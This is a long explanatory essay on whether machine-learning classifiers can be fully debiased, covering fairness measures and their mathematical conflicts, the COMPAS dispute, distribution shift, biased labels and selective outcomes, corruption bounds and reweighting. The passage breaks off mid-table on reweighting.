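# Can learned AI systems be fully debiased when the population changes?

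## What it would mean to remove all bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference between groups of people in a computer system's decisions or errors, according to a stated measure. Debiasing means changing the system's data, training or outputs to shrink that difference. Both terms are used mainly in machine learning, where a system learns its rules from past records instead of getting them from a programmer. Bias matters most when such a system helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or bail. Research grew quickly after May 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts used to assess defendants. The analysis found that the score's errors differed between Black and white defendants. Companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google have since released toolkits for detecting such differences.

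Many people who accept that debiasing helps also hold that it can never finish the job. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training data are imperfect. They carry past prejudice, cover some groups thinly and often record a stand-in for the outcome that matters.
2. A debiasing method fits its correction to those same data. Any equality it achieves, it achieves for the source population, meaning the people and outcomes that the data represent.
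3. The target population, meaning the people and outcomes that the system meets in use, differs from the source population.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the correction removes bias completely once the system is in use.

The conclusion is about guarantees. It doesn't mean that every system treats groups unequally wherever it is used, although people often confuse the two claims. Official wording tends to be more careful. NIST, the US government's standards institute, states that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system, in guidance that Nextgov's *NIST Advocates Human-Centric Focus of AI Tech* reported in March 2022. A system can have some risk of bias and still show no gap between groups among the people it serves.

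How much the argument proves depends on what counts as bias and on what "completely" means, and neither is obvious.

### What a classifier learns

Most of the systems in this debate are classifiers, which sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples. A lender, for instance, might have files on past borrowers, each containing features X (income, debts, payment history) and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A training program adjusts the rule to minimize the error in its predictions for these past cases. The trained rule usually produces a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. The lender then picks a cutoff and approves everyone who scores above it. The decision D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and G is the applicant's group.

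Deleting G from the files does not work well as a way to keep it out of the decision, because other features, alone or together, often predict the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective for that reason. Most later work instead compares the decisions across groups.

Like nearly all work in the field, their paper also assumes a single source distribution, which is one fixed pattern of features, outcomes and groups. The training examples and the cases on which the lender checks for discrimination both come from it. Hardt and his co-authors further assume that the lender knows the relevant parts of this distribution exactly, and they set sampling error aside. The argument above challenges both assumptions.

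Every lending decision falls into one of four categories. A true positive is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an approved applicant who would default. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. The fairness measures compare rates calculated from these categories.

### Four ways to count a gap

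Demographic parity asks only that the lender select every group at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of group a that gets a loan. The measure doesn't use outcomes, which makes it easy to check and also easy to criticize. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could choose creditworthy applicants from one group and choose carelessly from the other, and still pass as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They add that if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity.

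The impact ratio uses the same selection rates but divides them:

impact ratio of group b = P(D = 1 | G = b) / P(D = 1 | G = most selected group)

Demographic parity means that every group is selected at the same rate, so the ratio between any two groups' rates is 1. The US four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. If a company interviews 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7, which is below that threshold.

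The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which Constangy's *The Big Ten* dates to 1978. Its official standing is now in doubt because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job-discrimination law, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. The statute behind the guidelines, which lets workers challenge a hiring procedure for its unequal effects, stays in force even if the guidelines are rescinded.

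Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and his co-authors introduced, brings the true outcome in:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, the criterion requires equal true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. For y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates. A lender who cares only about creditworthy applicants can drop the y = 0 half, which leaves a weaker condition that the paper calls equal opportunity. A perfect predictor always meets the criterion, which generally gets easier to meet as predictions improve.

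Equal precision turns the question around. It starts from the approval and asks how often it was right:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Statisticians call this quantity the positive predictive value, or PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal PPV across groups "predictive parity". Calibration is a similar condition for scores. Within each group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. A well-calibrated score may still give groups unequal PPV at a particular cutoff.

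### Why the measures conflict

A fair lender would probably want all four, but problems arise when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Half of group a would repay, and a quarter of group b. The classifier has a precision of 0.8 in both groups, so an approved applicant is equally likely to repay in either. It also has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both, so applicants who would repay are equally likely to be refused.

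| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Would default | 500 | 750 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 200 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 50 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The false positive rates are 0.20 in group a and 0.067 in group b, so someone who would default is three times as likely to get a loan in group a. The impact ratio is 0.5.

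Nothing about this is peculiar to the numbers. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The group contains pN people who would repay, and the classifier approves p(1 − FNR)N of them. Precision fixes how many mistaken approvals accompany those correct ones, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV for each. Dividing the mistaken approvals by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the formula that Chouldechova published:

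FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group a and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.067 for group b. Because PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, only p can differ, and the false positive rate must differ with it.

The lender can close the gap in false positive rates, but only by opening a gap in another measure. If it keeps precision at 0.8 and lowers group a's false positive rate to 0.067, the false negative rate there rises to 0.73, so the lender turns away nearly three quarters of the people in group a who would have repaid. It can't instead raise group b's false positive rate to 0.20 at the same precision, because it would have to approve 600 good borrowers in a group that contains 250. If the lender gives up equal precision, it can have equalized odds, with both error rates at 0.2 in both groups. Precision in group b then drops to 0.57,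 because 150 of its 350 approvals would end in default.

Demographic parity would still fail. Under equalized odds, the difference in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. This gap is zero only if the base rates match or if the classifier approves good and bad risks at the same rate, and so doesn't distinguish between them.

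The dispute over COMPAS is an example of this. ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company that built it, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova reanalyzed data on 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found both claims accurate. The measured reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so at any cutoff where COMPAS had equal precision for both groups, its error rates had to differ. A false positive here is a person marked high risk who does not reoffend, so the group with the higher false positive rate is worse off, which is more debatable in the loan example. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age,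 sex, prior offenses and severity of charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores, at about the same time. They asked for calibration within each group, for the same average score among true positives in both groups (people who really have the outcome, whatever the system predicts), and for the same average score among true negatives. A short calculation shows why the three collide. Call the average score of people with the outcome u and of people without it v. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, so

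p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, which rearranges to v/(1 − u) = p/(1 − p)

If u and v are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so p must also be the same. The only exception is u = 1 and v = 0, where the score never errs and the division is undefined.

The theorem's only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions without being useful or accurate, for example by giving everybody the shared base rate as their score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a scoring rule can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of the exceptions.

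Chouldechova found that allowing even slightly unequal precision opened up a wide range of possible error rates for COMPAS, and she thought that giving up equal precision might be the better choice in at least some settings. The practical effect of the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates depends on how far apart the base rates are and how good the predictions are. A lender whose two groups have base rates of 0.90 and 0.88 may never notice it.

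More computing power will not help. Raghavan (2024) stresses in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the obstacle is mathematical, not computational, and that it limits a human judge who estimates risk as much as it limits software.

### How populations change

Everything so far concerns a single population, but the argument in steps concerns two. "Distribution shift" means any difference between them in the mix of people, their features or their outcomes. Three kinds of shift have their own names, based on which part of the pattern changes and which part stays the same.

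In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those features, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a lender might train its classifier on salaried employees and then open branches in a town full of self-employed people. The incomes on file would differ, but a person with a given income and payment history would be as likely to repay as before.

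In label shift, the outcome rates, P(Y), change while the distribution of features among people with each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose a lender tightens its rules and its rejected applicants apply to a competitor. The share of the competitor's applicants who would default rises from 5% to 10%, but the typical defaulter's file and the typical repayer's file don't change. Because Chouldechova's formula includes base rates, a shift that affects one group more than another can disturb the balance between the measures even if the classifier stays the same.

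Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given the features. For example, when interest rates rise sharply, many borrowers default on a level of debt they used to manage, even though their files look the same.

Real changes usually combine these kinds of shift. A recession alters who applies for loans, how many borrowers default and which features predict default, in the same quarter. The distinction still matters because proofs about what still holds after a shift rely on some part of the pattern staying the same, and which part differs from proof to proof.

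### Three readings of "fully debiased"

A company that calls its system fully debiased could be making any of three claims, and they differ enormously in strength.

Removing all bias could mean leaving no gap on one chosen measure in one population. The conflict between measures does not rule this out. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt et al., 2016) shows how to adjust the outputs of any learned predictor to satisfy equalized odds, provided that the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups in that population is known. A lender does not know this distribution exactly, because it has only a flawed sample of the population.

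Removing all bias could mean leaving no gap between groups on any measure in one population. The conflict between measures makes this impossible wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, as in most disputed cases. In this sense, the claim that every system is biased wherever people use it is close to true, but the reason has little to do with the step-by-step argument, because it doesn't depend on imperfect data or population shift. A lender with perfect records and an unchanging population would face the same conflict, and so would a loan officer working from memory.

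Removing all bias could also mean leaving no gap between groups in any population the system may ever be used on. If the claim concerns one chosen measure, the conflict between measures does not settle whether this is possible. A lender that ignores the files and approves applicants by lottery has the same selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in every group, apart from chance, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds however the population changes. It fails equal precision as soon as base rates differ, because the precision of a lottery is just the base rate. The step-by-step argument against full debiasing therefore needs the premise that the system has to be useful, which its supporters usually leave unstated. A useful classifier relies on features whose frequency, or whose link to the outcome, can change differently for different groups. Once the conflict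 between measures is set aside, the main open question is whether that premise is enough to rule out all guarantees or only guarantees against unlimited change.

Some philosophers would say that the every-measure reading asks for too much. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these statistical criteria that bears on fairness, because even an ideal predictor that ignores group membership can have unequal error rates. If Hedden is right, the theorem shows only that fairness is incompatible with something we had no reason to want. Deborah Hellman takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that calibration concerns beliefs while fairness concerns actions, so a measure of fairness should reflect how a decision maker trades one kind of error against the other. Raghavan surveys both positions and finds no consensus, so my lender cannot avoid the choice by appealing to an agreed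 definition.

### What the measures leave out

A system could have no gap on whichever measure one prefers and still be unfair. In the paper that made the formula famous, Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The same scores can do harm or good depending on whether a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence or an offer of support.

Group averages can also hide bias against subgroups. A lender might approve every young woman and every older man, but refuse every older woman and every young man. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for women, men, the young and the old, so checking sex or age alone would reveal no disparity. Auditors can check combinations of traits too, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups, and they soon become too small to measure reliably.

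The criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, like demographic parity and equal precision, is also limited because it depends only on the statistical relationships among decisions, outcomes and groups. They proved that two situations with quite different causes, which most people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can distinguish them.

The fairness measures are still useful. Raghavan, drawing on earlier work by Abebe and colleagues, suggests using them the way a doctor uses a diagnostic test, to catch egregious unfairness rather than to certify that a system is fair. Even this modest use requires deciding which gaps matter in the case at hand, because an imperfect system will always fail at least one of the tests when base rates differ between groups.

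## How imperfect data and small samples leave bias in a model

Training fits a model to records, so flaws in the records carry over into the model. The flaws can be in who is included or in what is recorded about them. Some do much more damage than others, and the one that gets the most public attention, the absence of a group, is often one of the milder ones.

### Missing and rare groups

Dark-skinned patients supply only 14% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin-disease photographs. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a diagnostic model on these images and found a true positive rate 9 percentage points lower for dark-skinned patients than for light-skinned ones. The shortage of images does not appear to be the main cause. When the team removed every dark-skinned patient from the training data but kept them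 in the test data, the gap grew only to 11 points, an increase within the variation between training runs.

They made eight comparisons of this kind on seven datasets. The table gives the gap in true positive rates for five of them. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on labels, described below.

| Data and groups | Original data | Group deleted | 20% of its positive labels flipped | All flipped |
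|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, dark and light skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Chest X-rays, women and men | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income records (Adult), women and men | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment records (Folktables), other and white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Deleting a group widened the gap significantly only for women in the X-ray and income data. In a comparison of married and unmarried people, the gap shrank from 0.36 to 0.29. A likely reason is that a rule learned from one group works for another as long as the same features predict the same outcome in both, so leaving a group out does harm where that relationship differs.

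The experiment shows what happens when a group shrinks from its present share to nothing, but not what would happen if the skin collection held as many dark-skinned patients as light-skinned ones. The researchers also kept the deleted groups in the test data, which a real developer usually can't do because the training and test records come from the same files. Nobody can measure the gap for a group that is missing from both, and sampling error makes the measured gap unreliable for a group that is merely rare.

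### Labels that record past decisions

A label is the outcome a model is trained to predict, and it is often someone's earlier judgment. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of an automated résumé scorer that learns from a biased hiring manager's scores. If the manager marked down good candidates from one group, the data labels them as weak, and a scorer that accurately reproduces those labels will also underrate good candidates from that group.

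Crime data are a well-known real example. Nobody has a record of every offense, so developers use arrests instead. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) treats this substitution as a possible source of distorted labels. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, and Ceccon and colleagues note that this biases crime data against Black Americans. The same bias may affect the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% that Chouldechova measured in Broward County.

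To measure the effect of bad labels, Ceccon and colleagues changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, which lead to treatment or another benefit, to negative. Changing a fifth of these labels raised the gap in the X-ray data from 0.01 to 0.09, a larger increase than deleting every woman had caused. Changing all of them raised it to 0.48.

The false labels barely changed the gap between groups on COMPAS and the employment data. Their effect depends on how easily the other features reveal a person's group. The researchers trained a second model to guess the group and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.998 on the X-rays and 0.93 for sex in the income data, but only about 0.69 on COMPAS and 0.68 on the employment data. Where the features don't separate the groups, the false labels pull down the predictions for everyone, and the gap stays small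 only because both groups do worse.

The researchers also suggest, on thinner evidence, that leaving a group out can be better than including it with even mildly biased labels. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference clearly exceeded the variation between runs in only one.

Bad labels also make tests for bias unreliable. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, using face photographs with deliberately corrupted outline labels. As the corruption level rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted outlines, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. A developer would normally have only the corrupted outlines and would conclude that the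 model was getting fairer.

### Features measured less well for one group

Sometimes the labels are right but the features are poor proxies for what matters, and worse for one group than another. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calls this measurement bias, where the outcome depends on a person's true features but the data contain noisy and biased versions of them.

Many credit scores take account of how many accounts a person holds. According to research cited in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), this puts younger applicants and recent immigrants at a disadvantage. A careful borrower who immigrated two years ago has a short credit history, so the lender can't distinguish them from a careless one. Medical records have a similar weakness, because people with poor access to doctors receive fewer diagnoses for the same illnesses.

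Measurement noise alone can cause a model to reject qualified applicants more often in one group than in another. Suppose creditworthiness averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and a lender wants to approve everyone above 60 but has only a noisy measurement of each applicant. The best estimate starts at the group average and moves toward the measurement by a fraction that reflects the measurement's reliability, say 0.9 in group a and 0.5 in group b. For applicants whose true value is 70, the estimates average 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 in group a and 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 in group b. If the noise is normally distributed, the lender approves nearly all of these applicants in group a and about half in group b.

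The groups in this example are equally creditworthy, every label is correct and the statistics are done properly. More files of the same kind would not remove the bias, so the lender needs a better measurement for group b.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

In most decisions where people worry about fairness, the decision itself affects what the decision-maker learns about the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases the defendant. Similarly, a child-welfare agency has detailed follow-up only on the reports its caseworkers chose to pursue.

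Kallus and Zhou showed how biased selection into the training data can undo a fairness correction. If loan officers used to demand more of group b than of group a, the members of group b who got loans have stronger files than its applicants in general. A developer might then adjust the cutoffs so that 80% of the good borrowers on file pass in each group. Fewer than 80% of all good applicants in group b would pass, because their files are weaker than those of the past borrowers. Group a faced lighter screening, so its rate would fall less, and the gap would reopen to group b's disadvantage.

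Kallus and Zhou studied real records from stop and frisk, a New York City program under which police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on the street. They used the records to train a model that picks out people likely to be carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that, on those records, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that across the city's whole population, the rate would still be 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

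To produce these citywide figures, Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stop records to match the city's mix of race and police precinct. They assumed that within each precinct and race, the people stopped resembled everyone else in their other recorded features. This is a strong assumption because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, and the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

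Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same program. They point out that officers notice things they never write down. Suppose that half of the Black pedestrians with a certain record behave suspiciously, and that 30% of this half carry contraband, compared with 2% of the other half. Unbiased officers who search only the suspicious half find contraband in 30% of their searches, while officers so biased that they search every Black pedestrian find it in 16%. A model trained on the biased officers' searches therefore predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians than one trained on the unbiased officers' searches. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

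The researchers tested the idea on data from 2008 to 2013 covering more than 350,000 searches. They hid some of the searches to imitate police forces with different degrees of bias. The more biased the imitated force, the fewer Black pedestrians the model placed in the riskier half.

The reversal depends on what the model predicts. If the label is whether an officer searched the person, the search rate in the example rises from 50% to 100% as the officers become biased, and the model learns their bias. The same happens, more weakly, if the developer counts everyone who was never searched as carrying nothing, which raises the recorded rate from 15% to 16%.

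The two papers are compatible. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depends only on recorded features, and ask whether an equalized model stays equal in a wider population. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers also act on unrecorded information, and ask how predictions shift as the officers' bias grows. A shift in a group's favor doesn't make the model fair, but the comparison undercuts the slogan "bias in, bias out", since even the direction of the error can depend on unrecorded information.

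### One set of records, many possible worlds

Developers often cannot find such errors by studying the data more closely, because quite different situations can produce exactly the same records. A low résumé score, for example, may mean that the candidate was weak or that the manager was biased.

Lending data has selective labels because a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It approves 800 from group a, of whom 720 repay, and 400 from group b, of whom 360 repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 90% in both groups, but the lender does not know whether the 200 applicants it refused from group a and the 600 it refused from group b would have repaid.

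| If the refused applicants... | Share of good borrowers approved, group a | Share approved, group b |
|---|---|---|
| in a would have repaid and in b defaulted | 78% | 100% |
| in a would have defaulted and in b repaid | 100% | 37.5% |

The records are consistent with any gap in true positive rates from 22 points in favor of group b to 62.5 points in favor of group a, including no gap. Narrowing this range would require outcomes for people whom the lender would normally refuse, since more records from the same lending policy wouldn't narrow it.

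Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that when outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, the data give only a range of answers about accuracy and fairness unless one makes assumptions about how people were selected. A single answer requires two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, those who were accepted and those who were refused would have had the same outcomes on average. This fails if a loan officer acted on an impression from an interview. The second is overlap, which means that people with any given set of features had some chance of acceptance. This fails if the lender refused everyone below a certain income.

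The range can still be useful. Liu and colleagues show that when the data establish that the current rule is not among the best available, one can construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They measure fairness by demographic parity, which compares the two groups' approval rates, here 80% and 40%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the lender can calculate this measure despite the missing outcomes.

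Other definitions of fairness are harder to check. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, depends on whether a person would have received a different decision as a member of another group, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) therefore calculate upper and lower limits for such measures, using COMPAS as their example.

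### What a small amount of corruption can do

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is a standard mathematical theory of learning from samples.) In their model, an adversary controls each training record with probability a. The adversary knows the true population and the learning method, and can replace the records it controls with anything.

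Let P0 be the share of the rarer group. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that for some problems, whatever the learning method and however many records it has, there is at least an even chance that the adversary succeeds in raising the demographic parity gap above that of the best available classifier by at least

a / (2 × P0 × (1 − P0) × (1 − a)), up to a maximum of 1

When a and P0 are small, this is of order a/P0, ignoring constant factors. If the adversary corrupts 1% of the records and the rarer group makes up 5% of the population, a/P0 is 0.2, while the exact formula gives about 0.11.

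The proof builds two worlds that yield the same records. In loan terms, most majority applicants have an ordinary file and repay, and most minority applicants have a different ordinary file and default. There are also two rare types of file, C and D, each belonging to about 0.5% of applicants. In world 1, C files come from minority applicants who repay and D files from majority applicants who default. In world 2, the two are swapped. The adversary in world 1 uses its 1% for fake records that look like world 2, and the adversary in world 2 does the reverse. Both sets of records then contain an equal mixture of the two worlds' rare files. The learning method must choose between approving C files and approving D files, and either choice is wrong in one of the worlds.

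The right rule approves about 10% of the minority applicants and the wrong one approves none, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.11. The example is contrived, because the learning method can choose only between these two rules, and even the right one has a gap of 0.89, compared with 1 for the wrong one. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that a rule that treats everyone alike would escape the bound if it were available.

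In another construction, the adversary adds a/(2 × P0) to the gap, here 0.10, while the classifier remains as accurate as any available, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. If the rarer group is only about 0.5% of the population, the adversary can force the largest possible gap by corrupting 1% of the records.

However, the theorem allows an adversary to choose the errors so that they hide which population the data came from. Ordinary mistakes, such as clerks' typos, aren't coordinated in this way and would usually do much less damage. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee without knowing what the errors are like, but it doesn't imply that a typical dataset with 1% bad records will produce a gap of 0.1.

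Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) reached more hopeful results than earlier work in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the classifier sometimes replace its prediction with the toss of a weighted coin. When an adversary corrupts a fraction *a* of the training data, a learner can then impose demographic parity and lose accuracy only in proportion to *a*, which is no more than it would lose without any fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, the loss is of order √*a*. For equalized odds, the adversary can still force a large loss however small *a* is.

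But Blum and colleagues require equal rates on the corrupted records, and the rates among real applicants may still differ. By their formula, corrupting 1% of the data can shift the measured selection rate of a group that makes up 5% of the data by up to 0.17. Randomization protects accuracy but may leave a gap among real applicants of order a/P0, where a is the fraction of data corrupted and P0 is the group's share.

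Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, give a guarantee about the true population. Their adversary sees all the records, picks any fraction *a* of them and changes the group listed in each. They extend the result to changes in labels and features. Their method searches for the most accurate classifier that meets two conditions on the corrupted records. The impact ratio must be above a slightly relaxed target, and the people selected from each group must make up a minimum share of all the records. The minimum share excludes classifiers whose impact ratio a few altered records could distort.

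With enough data, the error rate of the resulting classifier is at most about 2a above that of the best fair classifier. Its impact ratio falls short of the target τ by no more than about

8 × a × τ / (λ − 2a)

The guarantee depends on λ, a known minimum for the share of the whole population that the best fair classifier selects from any given group. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the classifier selects half of that group, λ is 0.1. With a target ratio of 0.8 and 0.1% of records corrupted, the shortfall is at most 0.07, so the true ratio is at least about 0.73. With 1% corrupted, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.8, so the true ratio could be as low as zero.

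In general, the formula gives no guarantee unless λ is more than ten times a. The 5% group in the earlier illustration can't meet that condition at 1% corruption, because its λ is at most 0.05. Celis and colleagues proved that without the assumption, no method can guarantee both reasonable accuracy and a reasonable impact ratio, however small the corruption. Their result and the lower bound both indicate that the limit depends on the amount of corruption relative to the size of the group. Methods that correct data have to work within that limit unless they have more information about the errors.

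### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that clean data would not solve the problem, and offers three theorems in support. Than compares groups by dividing the error rate outside some group b by the error rate inside it. A ratio of 1 means parity.

Theorem 1 concerns cases that are hard for everyone to predict. If even the best possible rule makes some errors in group b, then for any rule with a ratio of 1 or less,

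overall error ≥ ratio × lowest possible error in group b

Suppose the irreducible error is 20% for one tenth of people, the hard group, and 2% for the rest. Among 1,000 people, the best rule makes 20 errors in the hard group and 18 among the others, so the overall error is 3.8% and the ratio of the two error rates is 0.1. A developer can't bring the hard group's error below 20%, so equalizing the rates means raising everyone else's to 20%. Errors among the others then rise from 18 to 180, and the overall error rises to 20%. As a result, 162 more people get a wrong decision, with no improvement for the hard group.

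Philosophers call this leveling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Leveling down partway, by raising the majority's error to 10%, brings the ratio to 0.5 and the overall error to 11%, but still does not help the hard group.

The proof uses the fact that the overall error is a weighted average of the two groups' errors. At parity those errors are equal, and each is at least the irreducible error of group b, so the overall error must be at least that high. The result is correct, but it is narrower than Than's summary, "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", suggests, because the error is irreducible only with the features on file. In the example of noisy credit measurements, better information about group b would lower its minimum error and help its members directly.

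The theorem also applies only when no rule can bring the error to zero. Than lists demographic parity among the measures that fit the framework, with selection itself as the "cost". But a rule that selects nobody brings that quantity to zero, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. It also gives no bound for false negatives alone, because a lender can eliminate them by approving everyone. The trade-off holds for overall error rates, but the theorem doesn't establish it for every measure of fairness.

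Theorem 2 assumes that a perfect rule exists and that every label is correct. Than proves that, for any method that learns from n examples, the expected ratio is at least 1/4 in some world that meets these assumptions, and concludes that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. Parity is a ratio of 1, which is greater than 1/4, so the bound allows it. For example, a rule that tosses a fair coin for everyone has an error rate of 50% in both groups. As long as the small constant that Than introduces to avoid division by zero is no more than 0.5, this rule's ratio is exactly 1, so it satisfies the theorem with no gap in error rates.

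The proof does show a limit on accuracy. Than divides the people outside group b into at least 2n types and sets each type's correct answer by a coin toss. A sample of n examples covers at most half the types. The learner can only guess on the rest and is wrong half the time, so its expected error outside group b is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio's denominator is never more than 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

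In this world, a disparity appears only if the method is also required to get every case in group b right. Its expected gap is then at least 25 percentage points, because it still has to guess elsewhere. With a small sample and no assumption about how unfamiliar cases resemble familiar ones, no method can be guaranteed to be accurate for one group and nearly as accurate for another. Than compares this to the "no free lunch" theorem, which is a similar result about accuracy in general.

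The people who suffer are those outside group b, and the bound is the same whether they are 1% of the population or 99%, so the result has little to do with rare groups, though Than explains it that way. It also doesn't describe a fixed population, because the number of types has to grow with the number of examples. If the number of types were fixed, enough data would remove the error.

Than also infers that strict fairness may require exponentially many examples. That figure comes from letting the constant in the denominator shrink very slowly as the data grow, not from fairness itself. The same proof gives a worst-case overall error of at least a quarter of the share of people outside group b, whatever the constant and however many examples there are.

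Theorem 3 has the same inequality as Theorem 1, but the floor on the error now comes from the type of model. A lender might use a single cutoff on monthly income, which works well for salaried employees and badly for self-employed people with irregular incomes. If the best cutoff is wrong for 20% of the self-employed, then equal error rates mean an overall error of at least 20%, even with perfect records. Here the lender can lower the floor without harming its salaried customers by changing the type of model. If a model that also used average income over several years were wrong for only 5% of the self-employed, the floor would drop to 5%.

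## How debiasing methods work and what they promise

A developer who can't get better records can still change how a model uses the existing ones. The main options are to give some records more weight, train the model under a fairness constraint, adjust its decisions afterwards, or replace the features with ones that hide a person's group. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects and found that changes to training were the most common approach, at 44.8%, followed by changes to the data, at 37.9%.

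Every method is judged in much the same way. The developer sets aside a random share of the records, often a fifth, as held-out data, fits the model on the rest, and measures the gap on the held-out data. A small gap counts as success. Because the split is random, the held-out records come from the source population and have the same flaws as the training records.

### Reweighting the records

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training but not what the record contains. Kamiran and Calders, who developed the method, also experimented with "massaging" the data, which means changing some of the labels. Reweighting leaves the labels alone and gives each record the weight

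weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has them. Suppose an employer has 100 old applications, 60 from group a and 40 from group b, and hired 40 people from group a and 10 from group b.

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
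|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, hired | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
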